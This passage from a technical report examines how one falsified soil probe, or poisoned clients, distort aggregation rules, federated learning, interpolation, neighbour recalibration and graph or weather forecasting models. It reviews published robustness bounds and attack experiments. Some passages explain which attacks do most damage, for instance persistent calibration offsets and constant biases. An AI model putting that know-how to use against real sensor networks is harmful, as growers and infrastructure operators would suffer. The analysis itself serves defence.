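Now suppose that nobody has tampered with the five probes, and that the fifth field is sandy and truly at 80 cbar. The field is badly overdue for water, but the median and the trimmed mean are still 34, and neither will rise however dry that field gets. The plain mean is 42.4, which is also too low to open the valve, but it rises as the field dries and opens the valve once the field passes 118 cbar.

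A more sophisticated rule would not solve this, because the same five numbers can have two explanations. Suppose four sensors report 34 cbar and one reports 80 cbar, and at most one report is false. If the 80 is false, the mean of the honest readings is 34. If one of the 34s is false, the honest readings are three 34s and an 80, and their mean is 45.5. The reports are identical in both cases, so the rule must give the same answer. If it gives 34, it is right in the first case and 11.5 cbar too low in the second.

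Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, turn this into a general limit. They divide a rule's error, meaning the distance from its output to the honest mean, by the largest distance between any honest input and that mean. If a share δ of the inputs is false, no rule can guarantee a ratio below δ/(1 − 2δ) or 1, whichever is smaller. Once half the inputs are false, no guarantee of this kind is possible. For one false input in five, the limit is a third. In the example, the 80 lies 34.5 above the honest mean, so no rule can guarantee an error below a third of that, or 11.5.

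The limit hardly matters when the honest readings are close together. In the original example, they range from 30 to 36 cbar, so none is more than 3 cbar from their mean of 33. The median gives 34, an error of 1 cbar.

Another form of the limit uses the largest difference between any two honest participants. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) that with F adversaries among N participants, no method can guarantee an error below F/(N − F) times that difference. With one adversary among five participants, F/(N − F) is a quarter. The largest difference here is 46 cbar, from 34 to 80, so the limit is again 11.5 cbar.

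Sparse networks without a server can lose even more. In one network that Sundaram and Gharesifard describe, a quarter of the nodes form a group. Each node in the group is connected to three ordinary nodes, and each ordinary node has just one neighbour in the group. An ordinary node that allows for one adversarial neighbour must therefore allow for its neighbour in the group being the adversary. If all nodes are honest, and the best value is 80 for each node in the group and 34 for every other node, a method that always keeps honest nodes within the honest range must return 34. It ignores a quarter of the network, although the best value for the whole network is 45.5.

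#### The limit for jointly trained models

More training does not remove this kind of error. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, considered f clients out of n that train on false data. They proved that, in the worst case, the extra loss that remains is at least proportional to

(f/n) × (ζ²/μ)

where ζ² is a bound on how much honest clients' updates differ and μ describes how steeply the loss rises away from the best model. If the differences between stations double, the limit becomes four times as high. If one false client joins a network ten times larger, it falls to a tenth.

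A trimmed mean can reach a limit of this size, even against Byzantine participants, when each client sends a running average of its recent updates (momentum). The proof covers a broad class of loss functions, including some with irregular shapes, but not every neural network.

The same work compares corrupting all the data at a few clients with spreading the same overall share of false data over every client. The remaining error depends on how much the clients differ if the false data are concentrated, and on how much the data vary within each client if they are spread out. On farms with very different soils, one station with an entirely false record can therefore do more harm than the same amount of false data scattered over all stations. Concentrating the false data is also easier for an attacker who can reach only one station.

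#### A proof that attackers can be excluded

Shalom and colleagues offer a stronger-sounding guarantee that, after a finite time, the server will ignore every attacker and no honest client. Their server compares each client's change in weights with the median change among the others, records the largest difference in any one weight, and averages that difference over several rounds. If the average passes a threshold, the server marks the client for that period. It excludes any client marked in more than half of the periods so far, but keeps checking it and can let it back in.

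The argument works like repeated tosses of a biased coin. If an attacker gets a mark more than half the time and an honest client less than half the time, the marks will distinguish them after enough periods. The paper outlines the argument and leaves the detailed proofs to a longer version.

The guarantee requires an honest majority and data that come from the same distribution at every client. A station on sandy soil breaks the second assumption. Its updates may differ from the median in every period because of its soil, so collecting updates over more periods would only make the server more likely to exclude it.

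### False data compared with false updates

Many of these guarantees cover Byzantine participants, which can send arbitrary updates to the shared model. Researchers have reached different conclusions about how much weaker attackers are when they can only falsify data, because they measured different kinds of harm.

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under certain conditions, an attacker who can only falsify data is no weaker than one who can send false updates directly. If false updates that settle down over time can steer the shared model to some point, then some false dataset can bring it as close to that point as the attacker wants. The proof covers personalised federated learning, in which each participant has its own model and a penalty keeps it close to a shared one. It assumes that the losses are convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best,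 and that participants can recover the model that suits them by supplying enough data.

In linear regression with a squared-distance penalty, a single false data point is enough to steer the shared model. Its input values must grow in proportion to the number of participants, and its target value with the square of that number, so an ordinary outlier check could flag it in a large network. The attacker can use normal-sized points instead, but the number needed also grows with the square of the number of participants.

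An attacker probably can't use a soil probe to submit the single extreme point, because the probe cannot report a value beyond its scale and the attacker doesn't choose the weather data stored alongside the reading. A long series of moderate false readings is more realistic. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who controls only one column of the data, so the full equivalence may not apply to a falsified probe.

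The 2022 paper also found a simple way to limit the damage, which is to penalize the plain distance between each participant's model and the shared model instead of the squared distance. With the squared penalty, a participant's pull on the shared model keeps growing as its own model gets further away, while the plain penalty caps the pull. In a test on handwritten digits with ten honest participants, one attacker tried to make the model label every digit as the next one up. The attacker took over the shared model under the squared penalty and failed under the plain one. The geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all inputs, limits influence in a similar way.

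The 2024 paper found no important difference between the two adversaries in the error that remains in training. It proved a lower limit on the worst-case error when clients have false data, and its method achieves an upper limit of the same size against Byzantine participants, the stronger adversary. Protecting against them therefore leaves little extra error in the worst case.

#### How the two differ on new data

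A model that is very sensitive to single training examples may do well in training and badly on new data. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) examined how much a trained model changes when one honest training example changes.

Rules that select a group of inputs can be sensitive in this way. Suppose SMEA combines three readings of 20, 34 and 47 cbar and allows for one of them to be false. It averages the closest pair, 34 and 47, and gives 40.5. If the middle reading drops to 33, the closest pair becomes 20 and 33, and the result falls to 26.5, so a change of 1 cbar in one reading moves the result by 14 cbar. An attacker who controls an outer reading can set it so that a small change in the middle reading switches which pair the rule averages.

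Byzantine participants can exploit this further. In the worst case that Boudou and colleagues constructed, half of the honest clients push the model in one direction and half in the other. The attackers send updates that make SMEA discard one half's updates completely. They also watch the messages, and when they detect that a single honest example has changed, they switch to pushing the other way. A client with false data cannot do this under the paper's assumptions, because it commits to a dataset before training and its updates must follow from the loss on that data.

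If f of n clients misbehave by supplying false data, the instability they add is provably proportional to f/(n − f). If the f clients are Byzantine and make up at least a third of the total, the added instability is at least proportional to √(f/(n − 2f)). Ignoring constant factors, these values are 0.5 and 1 at exactly a third, and the gap widens as the share approaches a half.

One compromised probe in five falls below that range. There, the analysis gives only an upper limit for Byzantine clients and doesn't prove that they must do more harm than false data. In a numerical test with 15 clients, Byzantine attacks did more harm at every number of attackers from one to seven. It is not known whether the gap below a third is only a constant factor or becomes larger in some cases.

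A live sensor also fits the model imperfectly, because the attacker can change the false readings between training runs rather than commit to a fixed dataset. The updates still come from the correct procedure, but the proof for false data does not cover readings that respond to what the system does.

Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a client prove something about its data without revealing the data. A client could prove that its data lie within an allowed range and that its updates follow from a dataset it committed to earlier. Like attestation of the training software, this would limit a Byzantine participant to supplying false data. The proofs would not detect a plausible false reading, so the server would still need a robust rule.

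### When the plain mean does better

Robust rules are designed for the worst attack, so they can perform worse than the plain mean against a weak one. Peng and colleagues studied label poisoning, in which an attacker changes the answers in the training data but not the inputs. They proved that, for a common type of classifier, false labels can shift a client's update by only a limited amount. If that amount is similar to the ordinary differences between honest clients, the plain mean has the best possible error up to a constant factor, whatever the share of poisoned clients.

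The errors depend on δ, the share of poisoned clients, and ξ, the largest difference between an honest client's update and the honest average. The error is of order δ²ξ² for the mean, δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² for the trimmed mean, and δ²ξ²/(1 − 3δ)² for FABA. Centred clipping, which limits how far each input can pull the result away from a starting point, has an error of order δξ². With one poisoned client in five, and leaving out constant factors, the errors are 0.04ξ² for the mean, 0.11ξ² for the trimmed mean, 0.25ξ² for FABA and 0.20ξ² for centred clipping.

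The team tested this with ten clients, one of which had falsely labelled images. When each client held images of only one class, the mean gave the highest accuracy, although the attack made every rule less accurate. When every client had a random mix of images, the mean did clearly worse than the other rules on the simplest model. With neural networks and mixed data, most of the rules, including the mean, were almost as accurate as they were without an attack.

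The same reversal occurs with soil readings. Suppose one of five probes gives a false reading. Of the four honest probes, three read 34 cbar and the fourth, in the sandy field, reads 80 cbar, so the honest mean is 45.5 cbar.

| False reading (cbar) | Plain mean | Error of mean | Median | Error of median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 43.2 | 2.3 | 34 | 11.5 |
| 80 | 52.4 | 6.9 | 34 | 11.5 |
| 103 | 57.0 | 11.5 | 34 | 11.5 |
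| 138 | 64.0 | 18.5 | 34 | 11.5 |

The mean is more accurate until the false reading passes 103 cbar. If the four honest readings are close together, as in the original example, the median is more accurate even when the false reading is much less extreme. The better rule therefore depends on how extreme a false reading can be without being rejected, compared with how much the fields really differ.

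Soil forecasting also differs from label poisoning because a model that predicts tomorrow's tension from today's uses the same probe for both the input and the answer. A falsified probe therefore corrupts both, and the proof by Peng and colleagues does not cover that case.

A smaller error also does not always lead to a better irrigation decision. When the false probe reports 80, the mean is 52.4, which is closer than the median to the honest mean of 45.5. But a mean of 52.4 opens the valve, while the median keeps it shut, as the honest mean would have.

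## Experiments on models that read neighbouring sensors together

The mean and the median give one figure for a whole irrigation block. Software that estimates soil moisture field by field weights the probes differently for each field, so one false reading can badly distort one estimate and barely change another. This can happen without federated averaging or any other joint training, as long as the software uses one field's probe to estimate, correct or forecast soil moisture in a neighbouring field.

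### Interpolation

A common way to interpolate is to weight each nearby probe by one over the square of its distance. Suppose the five-probe example has a sixth field with no probe, and the software uses the three nearest. The field is equally far from the probes in fields 4 and 5 and twice as far from the one in field 3, so the weights are 1, 1 and ¼. With accurate readings of 36, 38 and 34 cbar, the estimate is 37 cbar. If the fifth probe reports 138, the estimate becomes

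(36 + 138 + ¼ × 34) / 2¼ = 81 cbar

The false probe has 44% of the weight here, compared with 20% in the mean of all five probes. If the sixth field has its own valve with a threshold of 50 cbar, any false reading above 68 cbar opens it. Opening the valve for the whole block required a false reading above 118 cbar.

The false probe affects the estimate less when it is farther away. If the sixth field were twice as far from the false probe as from the probe in field 4, and nothing else changed, the estimate would be 53 cbar. If it were three times as far, the estimate would be 44 cbar.

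Such an estimate always lies between the lowest and highest readings. It also depends only on the current readings, so once the grower removes the fifth probe, the next estimate drops to 36 cbar.

A false reading can also distort kriging's estimate of how soil varies with distance, which the software usually calculates from the squared differences between pairs of readings. The true difference between fields 4 and 5 is 2 cbar, and its square is 4. The false reading raises the difference to 102 cbar and the square to 10,404. If the software refits the estimate to the current readings, one false value makes the soil look far more variable than it is, which can change the weights of the accurate probes too.

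### Recalibration against neighbours

Cheap sensors drift, so a system may correct each one by comparing it with its neighbours. Suppose the probe in field 4 reads 36 cbar and the software corrects it halfway towards the false 138. The software adds 51 cbar, so the probe now reads 87. Because the software stores the 51 as a calibration constant, the probe keeps reading 51 cbar too high after the grower removes the sensor that sent the false reading. If rain brought the soil down to 15 cbar, the probe would report 66.

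If the software corrects all four uncompromised probes in this way, their readings become 84, 85, 86 and 87. The grower then replaces the fifth probe with a working one that reads 38. The mean is 76 cbar, so the valve opens over moist soil even though all the hardware works.

Running the correction again may not help. Suppose the software compares field 4's 87 with the new probe's 38 and moves each halfway towards the other. Both now read 62.5, about 25 cbar too high, and because they agree, comparing them again would not reveal the error. To undo the damage, the operator has to restore constants saved before the attack or check the probes against an independent measurement.

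This method is risky even without an attacker because it assumes that neighbouring soils are equally wet, which was often untrue in the Mississippi soybean fields.

### How each layer extends a false reading's reach

Graph models are neural networks that link each sensor to others, usually those nearby. Each layer calculates a new set of numbers, called features, for every sensor from that sensor's own features and those of the sensors linked to it. After one layer, a false reading affects the features of the sensors linked directly to the one that sent it. After two, it also affects the features of the sensors linked to those, and so on.

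Suppose the five fields lie in a row and each layer averages a field's value with those of the fields next to it. The table shows how far each value is from what it would have been with accurate readings.

| Layers | Field 1 | Field 2 | Field 3 | Field 4 | Field 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 28 | 42 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 13 | 27 | 35 |
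| 4 | 2 | 6 | 15 | 25 | 31 |

The error reaches one more field with each layer and shrinks as it spreads. In the network with a node that never changed its estimate, the other nodes eventually converged on the false value. Here the layers also average the false sensor's value with those of its neighbours, and the averaging stops after a fixed number of layers. But a trained model learns its own weights instead of simply averaging, and those weights can make an error larger as well as smaller.

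Convolutional models similarly spread the effect of a false value across a grid, such as a moisture map. Each layer with a three-by-three filter extends the effect by one cell in every direction.

A false reading can spread even further when a model forecasts several steps ahead. Many models predict the next step, then use that prediction as input for the following one. A two-layer graph model that predicts three steps ahead this way can carry a false reading six links from its source.

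If the model was already trained on accurate data, the false reading does not change its weights. The reading's effect ends when it drops out of the recent history that the model takes as input.

The number of layers determines how far a false reading can reach, but measuring the damage it does requires experiments. Those described below altered traffic, weather, engine or image data in software. None used soil data or tampered with a physical sensor.

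### One false sensor in traffic forecasts

Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun (2021), in *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, tested a situation close to a single falsified probe. They used speed records from 200 road detectors in California and three graph models that predicted traffic 15 minutes ahead. Their attack changed one detector's readings by up to about 15 km/h, a variation they found to be common in the data.

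The attack relied on full access to the model. The team first searched for the detector that would disrupt the most forecasts. They then calculated which changes to its recent readings would push the predictions furthest in the wrong direction. Because an attacker can't know future traffic, the team aimed for the opposite of current conditions. They pushed the forecast towards the highest speed in the data where traffic was slow, and towards the lowest where it was fast.

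The table shows how much the average percentage error of the forecasts rose, relative to the error without an attack.

| Change to the readings | STGCN | DCRNN | Graph WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated, at the most damaging detector | 15.2% | 16.7% | 15.5% |
| Calculated, at the detector with most links | 4.5% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Random noise, at the most damaging detector | 1.7% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
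| Calculated, at all 200 detectors, 2 km/h each | 15.4% | 15.6% | 16.2% |

A carefully calculated change at one detector did about as much harm as a much smaller change at every detector. However, the harm is measured relative to the original error, so a forecast that was off by 10% on average would be off by about 11.5% after the attack.

The damage was also uneven. Errors rose by more than 30% at 17 to 22 of the 200 locations, depending on the model. In one example, the forecast became much worse at a detector on the same highway as the false one and changed less at another. In a test on a network of 100 detectors in Los Angeles, a change of 15 km/h at one detector raised the error by at least 5% at 69 to 82 locations, but by more than 40% at one location at most.

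Knowing the model made the attack much more effective. Random noise of similar size at the same detector raised the error by only about 2%, and even that test helped the attacker somewhat, because the team had used the model to choose the detector. Choosing the detector with the most links, which an attacker might guess from a map, had less than half the effect of the best choice. The team suggest that a well-connected detector's neighbours partly make up for its false readings.

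*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (2022) reports a larger effect from altering a few randomly selected locations in the San Francisco Bay Area. Accuracy at neighbouring locations fell by up to about 47%, but this is the worst result, and the average drop could be much smaller. The paper also proves that the possible damage depends on how many locations the attacker alters, how large the changes are, and the largest number of links at any one location. Farms that link every probe to every other therefore have a reason to check whether the model needs all those links.

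### Adversarial observations in weather models

Weather models are relevant to irrigation because controllers use their forecasts and the models combine data from neighbouring places. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked Google's GenCast, which predicts global weather from two recent states of the atmosphere, each with over five million values on a grid of 65,160 points. Before such a model runs, separate data assimilation software merges measurements from satellites, weather stations and other sources into the grid. The team changed the finished grid instead of the measurements.

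The researchers picked 100 populated places and a random time in 2022 for each, then tried to make the model predict extreme wind, heat or rain there two days later. As in the traffic attack, they used the model itself to calculate what noise to add. They limited the noise to 0.25% of the typical error in a short-range forecast. At that limit, the attack raised the predicted temperature by an average of 24.6 °C, the wind speed by 30.7 m/s and rainfall by 221 mm over 12 hours. Noise of about 0.08% was enough to make the wind and temperature forecasts count as extreme, and less than 0.05% was enough for rain.

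The attack could also hide real events. In a test based on Cyclone Amphan, which hit South Asia in 2020, the altered forecast showed the storm dropping its rain over the sea and weakening before it reached land.

According to the abstract, the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements. In the method, however, the percentage is the size of the added noise, which the attack spreads over the whole grid. The attack therefore works by coordinating millions of tiny changes, and the result doesn't mean that somebody could fabricate a storm by controlling one in a thousand weather stations. The team consider a polar-orbiting satellite a plausible source for changes on that scale because it passes over almost everywhere about twice a day, whereas a single soil probe measures only one place.

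Spreading the noise across the grid also made the attack hard to detect. The team tested for unusually high variation in the grid and assumed, unrealistically, that the defender knew the normal variation exactly. The test still caught only about 3% of the wind and temperature attacks and 0.2% of the rain attacks. A single probe that jumps by 100 cbar would be much easier to find by testing that probe's readings alone.

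#### An attack limited to one region

In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a more local attack on another weather model, FourCastNet. They used full access to the model to make its 24-hour forecast resemble the conditions expected after 120 hours. The attack worked whether they could change every variable or only the temperature near the ground.

They then limited the temperature changes to a patch over South America, about 6% of the grid. The forecast changed there, but it didn't match the pattern they wanted. They suggest that the model dilutes a local change by mixing information from different places. The five-field table shows the same weakening with distance, which makes precise control harder for an attacker who can reach only a small area.

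The team describe their changes as smaller than ordinary random noise, which the model tolerates. In total size, the temperature attack was 57% as large as the noise and the regional attack 11%. But the noise affected all 20 variables everywhere, while the attacks changed only one. Averaged over only the values each attack altered, the temperature changes were about 2.5 times as large as the noise and the regional changes about twice as large. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the model is sensitive to local changes too small to notice.

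### Constant offsets without knowledge of the model

Someone who tampers with a cheap probe is more likely to add a fixed amount to every reading than to calculate a new change each time. In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence*, Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) compared how random noise and a constant bias affect FourCastNetv2, the successor to FourCastNet. They added each to all 73 variables at every grid point, then used the model to predict the hurricane's path over 84 hours.

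With random noise of up to 10% of each variable's normal spread, the predicted storm track stayed close to the real one. The error grew from 20% upwards, but even at 50% the predicted storm moved in roughly the right direction. The team repeated each test 30 times.

A constant bias turned the forecasts into nonsense within a few steps, probably because the model rescales its inputs using a fixed average and spread for each variable. Random errors largely cancel out over many points, but a bias moves every input in the same direction, away from the values the model trained on.

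However, the team measured noise against a variable's normal spread and bias against its average value. Average air pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hPa, so even the smallest bias tested, 2%, shifts the pressure by about 20 hPa worldwide. The experiment shows that a large offset everywhere can break the model, but not that an offset is more harmful than noise of the same size.

Rescaling can cause trouble for a soil model too. Suppose a model was trained on readings with an average of 34 cbar and a standard deviation of 10 cbar. A false reading of 138 cbar then enters the network as 10.4 standard deviations above the average. Training did not cover such values, so the model's output for that field and the linked ones may be unpredictable. An offset of 15 cbar would usually keep the reading within the range of the training data, and the model would treat it as ordinary dry soil.

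Lizerbram and colleagues also gave the model completely random starting conditions. Within 84 hours, it was producing smooth, weather-like pressure maps. A model may therefore turn bad sensor data into a normal-looking forecast, so a farmer can't judge the sensors by whether the forecast looks plausible.

*False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning enabled Predictive Analytics* (Mode, Calyam and Hoque, 2019) reports an earlier experiment that altered readings from 3 of the 21 sensors in simulated records of aircraft engines. Three types of neural network used those records to predict how long each engine could run before it needed repair. The false values stayed within each sensor's published limits, so an attacker could choose them from a datasheet. The attack either lasted a short time or continued from a certain moment onwards.

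The false values seriously distorted the predictions of all three networks. The convolutional network was the most sensitive, while a gated recurrent unit, a network designed for sequences, was the most accurate and the least affected. This is some evidence that an attacker can mislead a model without knowing its weights. But the sensors measured different properties of one engine, so the attack is closer to falsifying several instruments at one weather station than to falsifying one probe in a network that covers many fields.

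### SHEATH and devices that pass on features

Small devices sometimes share the work of running one neural network, with each device calculating a layer and sending the resulting features to the next. In *SHEATH*, Asif, Kazmi and colleagues studied what happens when one device sends false features. They simulated the devices on a single computer and used image classifiers, including one that recognized handwritten digits.

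The digit classifier was 98.87% accurate without an attack. When the attacker added random noise to 65% of the feature values, accuracy fell to 85.49% with weak noise and 18.43% with stronger noise. Reversing the sign of 95% of the values reduced accuracy to 4.23%. The attacker needed to know only the part of the network on the compromised device.

The defence, SHEATH, runs on a trusted device. It receives the same input as the suspect device and recalculates a few of that device's features. In an undisturbed system, the two results are identical, so any difference signals an attack. If they differ, SHEATH discards the suspect device's output and uses a small network, trained in advance, to estimate the missing features from the recalculated ones. In one test, it recalculated 5 sets of features and estimated the other 59.

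With the defence, accuracy was 97.55% at every level of random noise and 97.36% when the attacker reversed signs. Accuracy didn't depend on the strength of the attack because the rebuilt features contain none of the false ones.

Checking more features makes detection more reliable. In the digit classifier, SHEATH identified 95.13% of cases correctly with one set of features and all of them with ten. Detection alone took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.28 seconds for repeating all of the suspect device's work. When SHEATH also had to rebuild the features, it took 0.67 seconds, so repeating the work would have been faster during an attack.

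The method also fails if two devices in a row are compromised, because the trusted device can no longer rely on the input it receives.

SHEATH would not detect a falsified soil probe. If the probe reports 138 cbar, every device can process that number correctly, and the trusted device will compute exactly the same features from it. The accuracy losses don't apply to a probe attack either, because SHEATH's attacker changes a large share of the features directly, while someone with one false probe can only change an input from which the network computes the features.

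### What an attacker with one cheap probe can do

An attacker needs only the false probe and a rough idea of the neighbouring readings to carry out the interpolation and recalibration attacks. Both attacks follow from the arithmetic of the rules themselves, so they work on any system that uses those rules without further checks. Recalibration is the more serious weakness because the error remains after the probe is removed.

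In a graph model, a probe that reports false readings can affect fields several links away, but the 15–17% increase in error from the traffic study probably would not apply to a farm. That attack required the model's weights and the freedom to choose the most damaging detector. Some weather models are public, so an attacker can download them and calculate changes to their inputs in advance, but a farm's own model may be harder to get.

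Learning about a hidden model by trial and error would be slow. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that 1,000 attempts on a weather model that runs every 12 hours would take about 500 days. The same number of attempts on an irrigation controller that makes one decision a day would take nearly three years. An attacker with access to the readings and forecasts could instead train a copy of the model and plan the attack on that, but collecting enough data would also take time.

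The random-noise test, with its 2% increase, is closer to what an uninformed attacker could do. It may still underestimate the harm, because random noise partly cancels out over time, unlike a constant offset. Liu and colleagues used a constant change to rank the detectors, but they calculated it from the model and didn't report how much it raised the overall forecast error.

One reading can also reach a larger share of a small network. The traffic network had 200 detectors, while in a block of five probes, a model with four layers would carry one reading to every field. However, traffic jams spread along roads within minutes, so neighbouring detectors are useful to a traffic model. Water usually moves much more slowly between fields, so a model trained on soil data might give neighbours less weight, especially if each field already has a working probe.

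As in the five-probe example, the effect on irrigation depends on how close the soil is to the threshold. If a forecast of 45 cbar is normally off by 10%, or 4.5 cbar, a 15% increase in that error adds about 0.7 cbar. That would rarely open a valve set to 50 cbar. The error can be much larger in a field next to the false probe, and might open the valve there.

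## Experiments on forecasting models trained jointly across stations

When stations train a model together, false readings can alter its weights, and every station then uses the altered model. False readings did not alter the weights of the traffic and weather models described above. Two experiments, one with soil tension in Indiana and one with air temperature in Europe, tested how much harm a few bad participants can do, and their results seem to conflict.

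### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated averaging as a way to train models on phones without collecting the phones' data. Each round has four steps:

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current weights.
2. Each client splits its data into small batches. For each batch, it compares the model's predictions with the recorded values and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It may go through all its data several times.
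3. Each client sends its new weights to the server.
4. The server averages them and starts the next round from the result.

The adjustment in step 2 is

w ← w − η ∇ℓ(w; b)

where ℓ(w; b) is the model's error on batch b, ∇ℓ is the slope of that error for each weight, and η is the step size. The average in step 4 is

w(t+1) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ(t+1)

where wₖ(t+1) are the weights from client k, nₖ is its number of training examples, and n is the total for all clients in the round.

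The simplest model is a single number, a constant forecast of soil tension. If each station in the five-probe example trains until that number matches its own readings, the stations send 30, 32, 34, 36 and 138, and the server's average is again 54 cbar. If the false station has twice as many examples as each other station, it counts twice, and the average rises to 68 cbar.

The server usually has to trust each client's report of how many examples it has. In Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, the server takes this count from the client's reply, according to Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.fedtrimmedavg* (2025). Someone who alters the client's software could therefore inflate the count, but someone who falsifies only the probe could not.

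Some of the method's privacy features also make it harder to deal with a bad client. McMahan and colleagues note that the server doesn't need to know who sent an update and has no reason to keep updates after applying them. Without that information, an operator cannot trace a suspicious change to one station or subtract that station's past contributions. The paper explicitly leaves clients that send corrupted updates outside its scope.

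### Where a false reading enters

A training example pairs inputs, such as soil temperature and air pressure, with a target, the value the model should learn to predict. In the Indiana experiment, the target was soil tension, and the inputs included no soil moisture readings from any depth. A falsified tension reading would therefore enter the training data only as a target.

Suppose the model predicts 40 cbar when the true tension is 38. Training lowers the prediction slightly because it is 2 cbar too high. If the probe reports 138 instead, the prediction appears 98 cbar too low. With squared error, the usual measure, the adjustment is proportional to the difference, so training raises the prediction by 49 times as much as it would have lowered it.

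Other systems use the reading as an input. *On-Device Federated Learning for Energy-Efficient Smart Irrigation* (Dakhia, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict whether a field needs irrigation from inputs that include soil moisture. The effect of a false reading on such a model depends on where the target comes from. If software sets the target by applying a threshold to the same reading, a false reading of 138 cbar is labeled "irrigate". That example still follows the rule, so the model learns nothing wrong from it. If the target records what the grower did, the same reading may be paired with "no irrigation", and the model may learn to leave dry fields unwatered.

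Rescaling can also change the effect of false readings. The stations in Indiana each rescaled their data so that the lowest value became 0 and the highest became 1. If a station rescales its targets this way too, adding 30 cbar to every reading has no effect on training, because the lowest and highest values move by the same amount. A single extreme value has a much larger effect because it stretches the range. If genuine readings range from 20 to 60 cbar, a reading of 40 becomes 0.5, but one false reading of 200 lowers that to 0.11. The shared model then trains on values that make most of the station's soil look much wetter than it is.

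### Random updates in the Indiana network

The Wabash Heartland Innovation Network runs weather stations in ten counties of north-central Indiana. Researchers simulated joint training with data that 144 of these stations recorded in May 2020. Each station was a client, and 40 took part in each round. A neural network with about 800 weights learned to predict soil tension four inches below the surface. Its average error was about 7.8 cbar, compared with 7.25 cbar when the researchers trained it on all the data in one place.

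The researchers then made 5%, 10% or 20% of the clients send random updates instead of trained ones. They scaled each random update to the size of a genuine one, so the server could not reject it for being too large. They also varied how unevenly they divided the data among the clients. The table gives the average error in cbar. The first column of results, with very slight noise in the inputs, is the baseline.

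| Differences between clients | Slight input noise | 5% random | 10% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts in the inputs | 8.0 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| Mildly uneven data | 8.3 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Moderately uneven data | 14.1 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 16.9 |
| Very uneven data | 14.2 | 14.5 | 15.6 | 16.0 |

The researchers reported no catastrophic failures, and the table supports this. The largest increase in error was about 28%, while uneven data alone raised the error by more than 70%. In the two middle rows, 20% bad clients was hardly worse than 5%.

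Shorter training may account for some of the increase in error. With mildly uneven data, training ran for 60 rounds in the baseline but stopped after an average of 19 when 20% of clients sent random updates. With very uneven data, the results varied by more than 10 cbar, so the differences in that row could be due to chance.

The experiment also tested noisy inputs and wrong targets. Changing up to 20% of the targets at random moved the average error by less than 0.1 cbar, but the network's predictions depended little on its inputs. Its error was 8.2 cbar with one input and 8.1 with 17. A model that makes almost the same predictions whatever its inputs are will also tolerate noise in them. The researchers describe the wrong targets as randomly "flipped" but don't explain what this means for a continuous quantity such as tension, so it is hard to judge how severe that test was.

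None of these tests included a probe that always reads too high or too low. The clients with random updates could, like any Byzantine participant, send whatever updates they chose, but random updates are about the least effective attack.

### Biased targets in nine European regions

Chichifoi, Merizzi and Colajanni (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Federated Learning for Temperature Forecasting*, tested errors that are always in the same direction. They used 2015–2020 temperatures from CERRA, a reconstruction of past European weather that combines observations with a weather model. They divided the map into nine square regions, treated each as a client, and trained a network to forecast the temperature three hours ahead.

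In the bias attack, the compromised regions trained on targets that were 2 °C too low. In the patch attack, they trained on maps with a false hot spot in one corner. The hot spot covered about a tenth of the region and showed about 45 °C, the highest temperature on the team's scale. The team ran both attacks with ordinary federated averaging, and again with a trimmed mean of each weight.

The table shows the attacks that began in the first round. Mean bias is the average of forecast minus true temperature, and the other columns show the mean squared error.

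| Regions with false targets | Mean bias, plain averaging (K) | Squared error, plain averaging | Squared error, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | 4.12 | 4.39 |
| 1, bias | −1.88 | 7.74 | 4.68 |
| 3, bias | −2.08 | 8.60 | 4.30 |
| 5, bias | −2.09 | 8.25 | 4.35 |
| 1, patch | 0.39 | 4.27 | 15.81 |
| 3, patch | 0.18 | 4.74 | 33.35 |
| 5, patch | 1.11 | 22.17 | 22.42 |

With plain averaging, the bias attack did almost as much damage from one region as from five, while the patch attack did little until most regions were compromised. The trimmed mean almost completely removed the effect of the bias attack but made the patch attack much worse when one or three regions were compromised.

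Each client in this experiment represents a region about 350 km across with 4,096 temperature values at every time step, and the bias attack changed all of them. In the Indiana network, by contrast, falsifying one probe would be enough to corrupt all of a client's targets, because they come from one station's soil readings at one depth.

### Why constant errors do more harm than random ones

The two experiments are compatible because random errors, unlike constant ones, mostly cancel out. Suppose 8 of 40 clients (20%) misbehave and every update has length 1. If all eight push the weights in the same direction, they move the average by 8/40, or 0.2. If each pushes in its own random direction, they move it by about √8/40, or 0.07.

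The gap grows with every round. After 100 rounds, the constant pushes add up to 20, while the random ones add up to only about 0.7 because they also cancel from one round to the next. These totals leave out the honest clients, which pull the weights back in both cases, so they are useful for comparing the two attacks but not for estimating how far the model would move.

Random updates are also unlikely to shift the forecasts in any particular way. In a model with 800 weights, only about 1/28 of a random update's length lies along any given direction, such as the one that makes every forecast drier. A false probe that always reads too high moves the weights in roughly that direction with every update.

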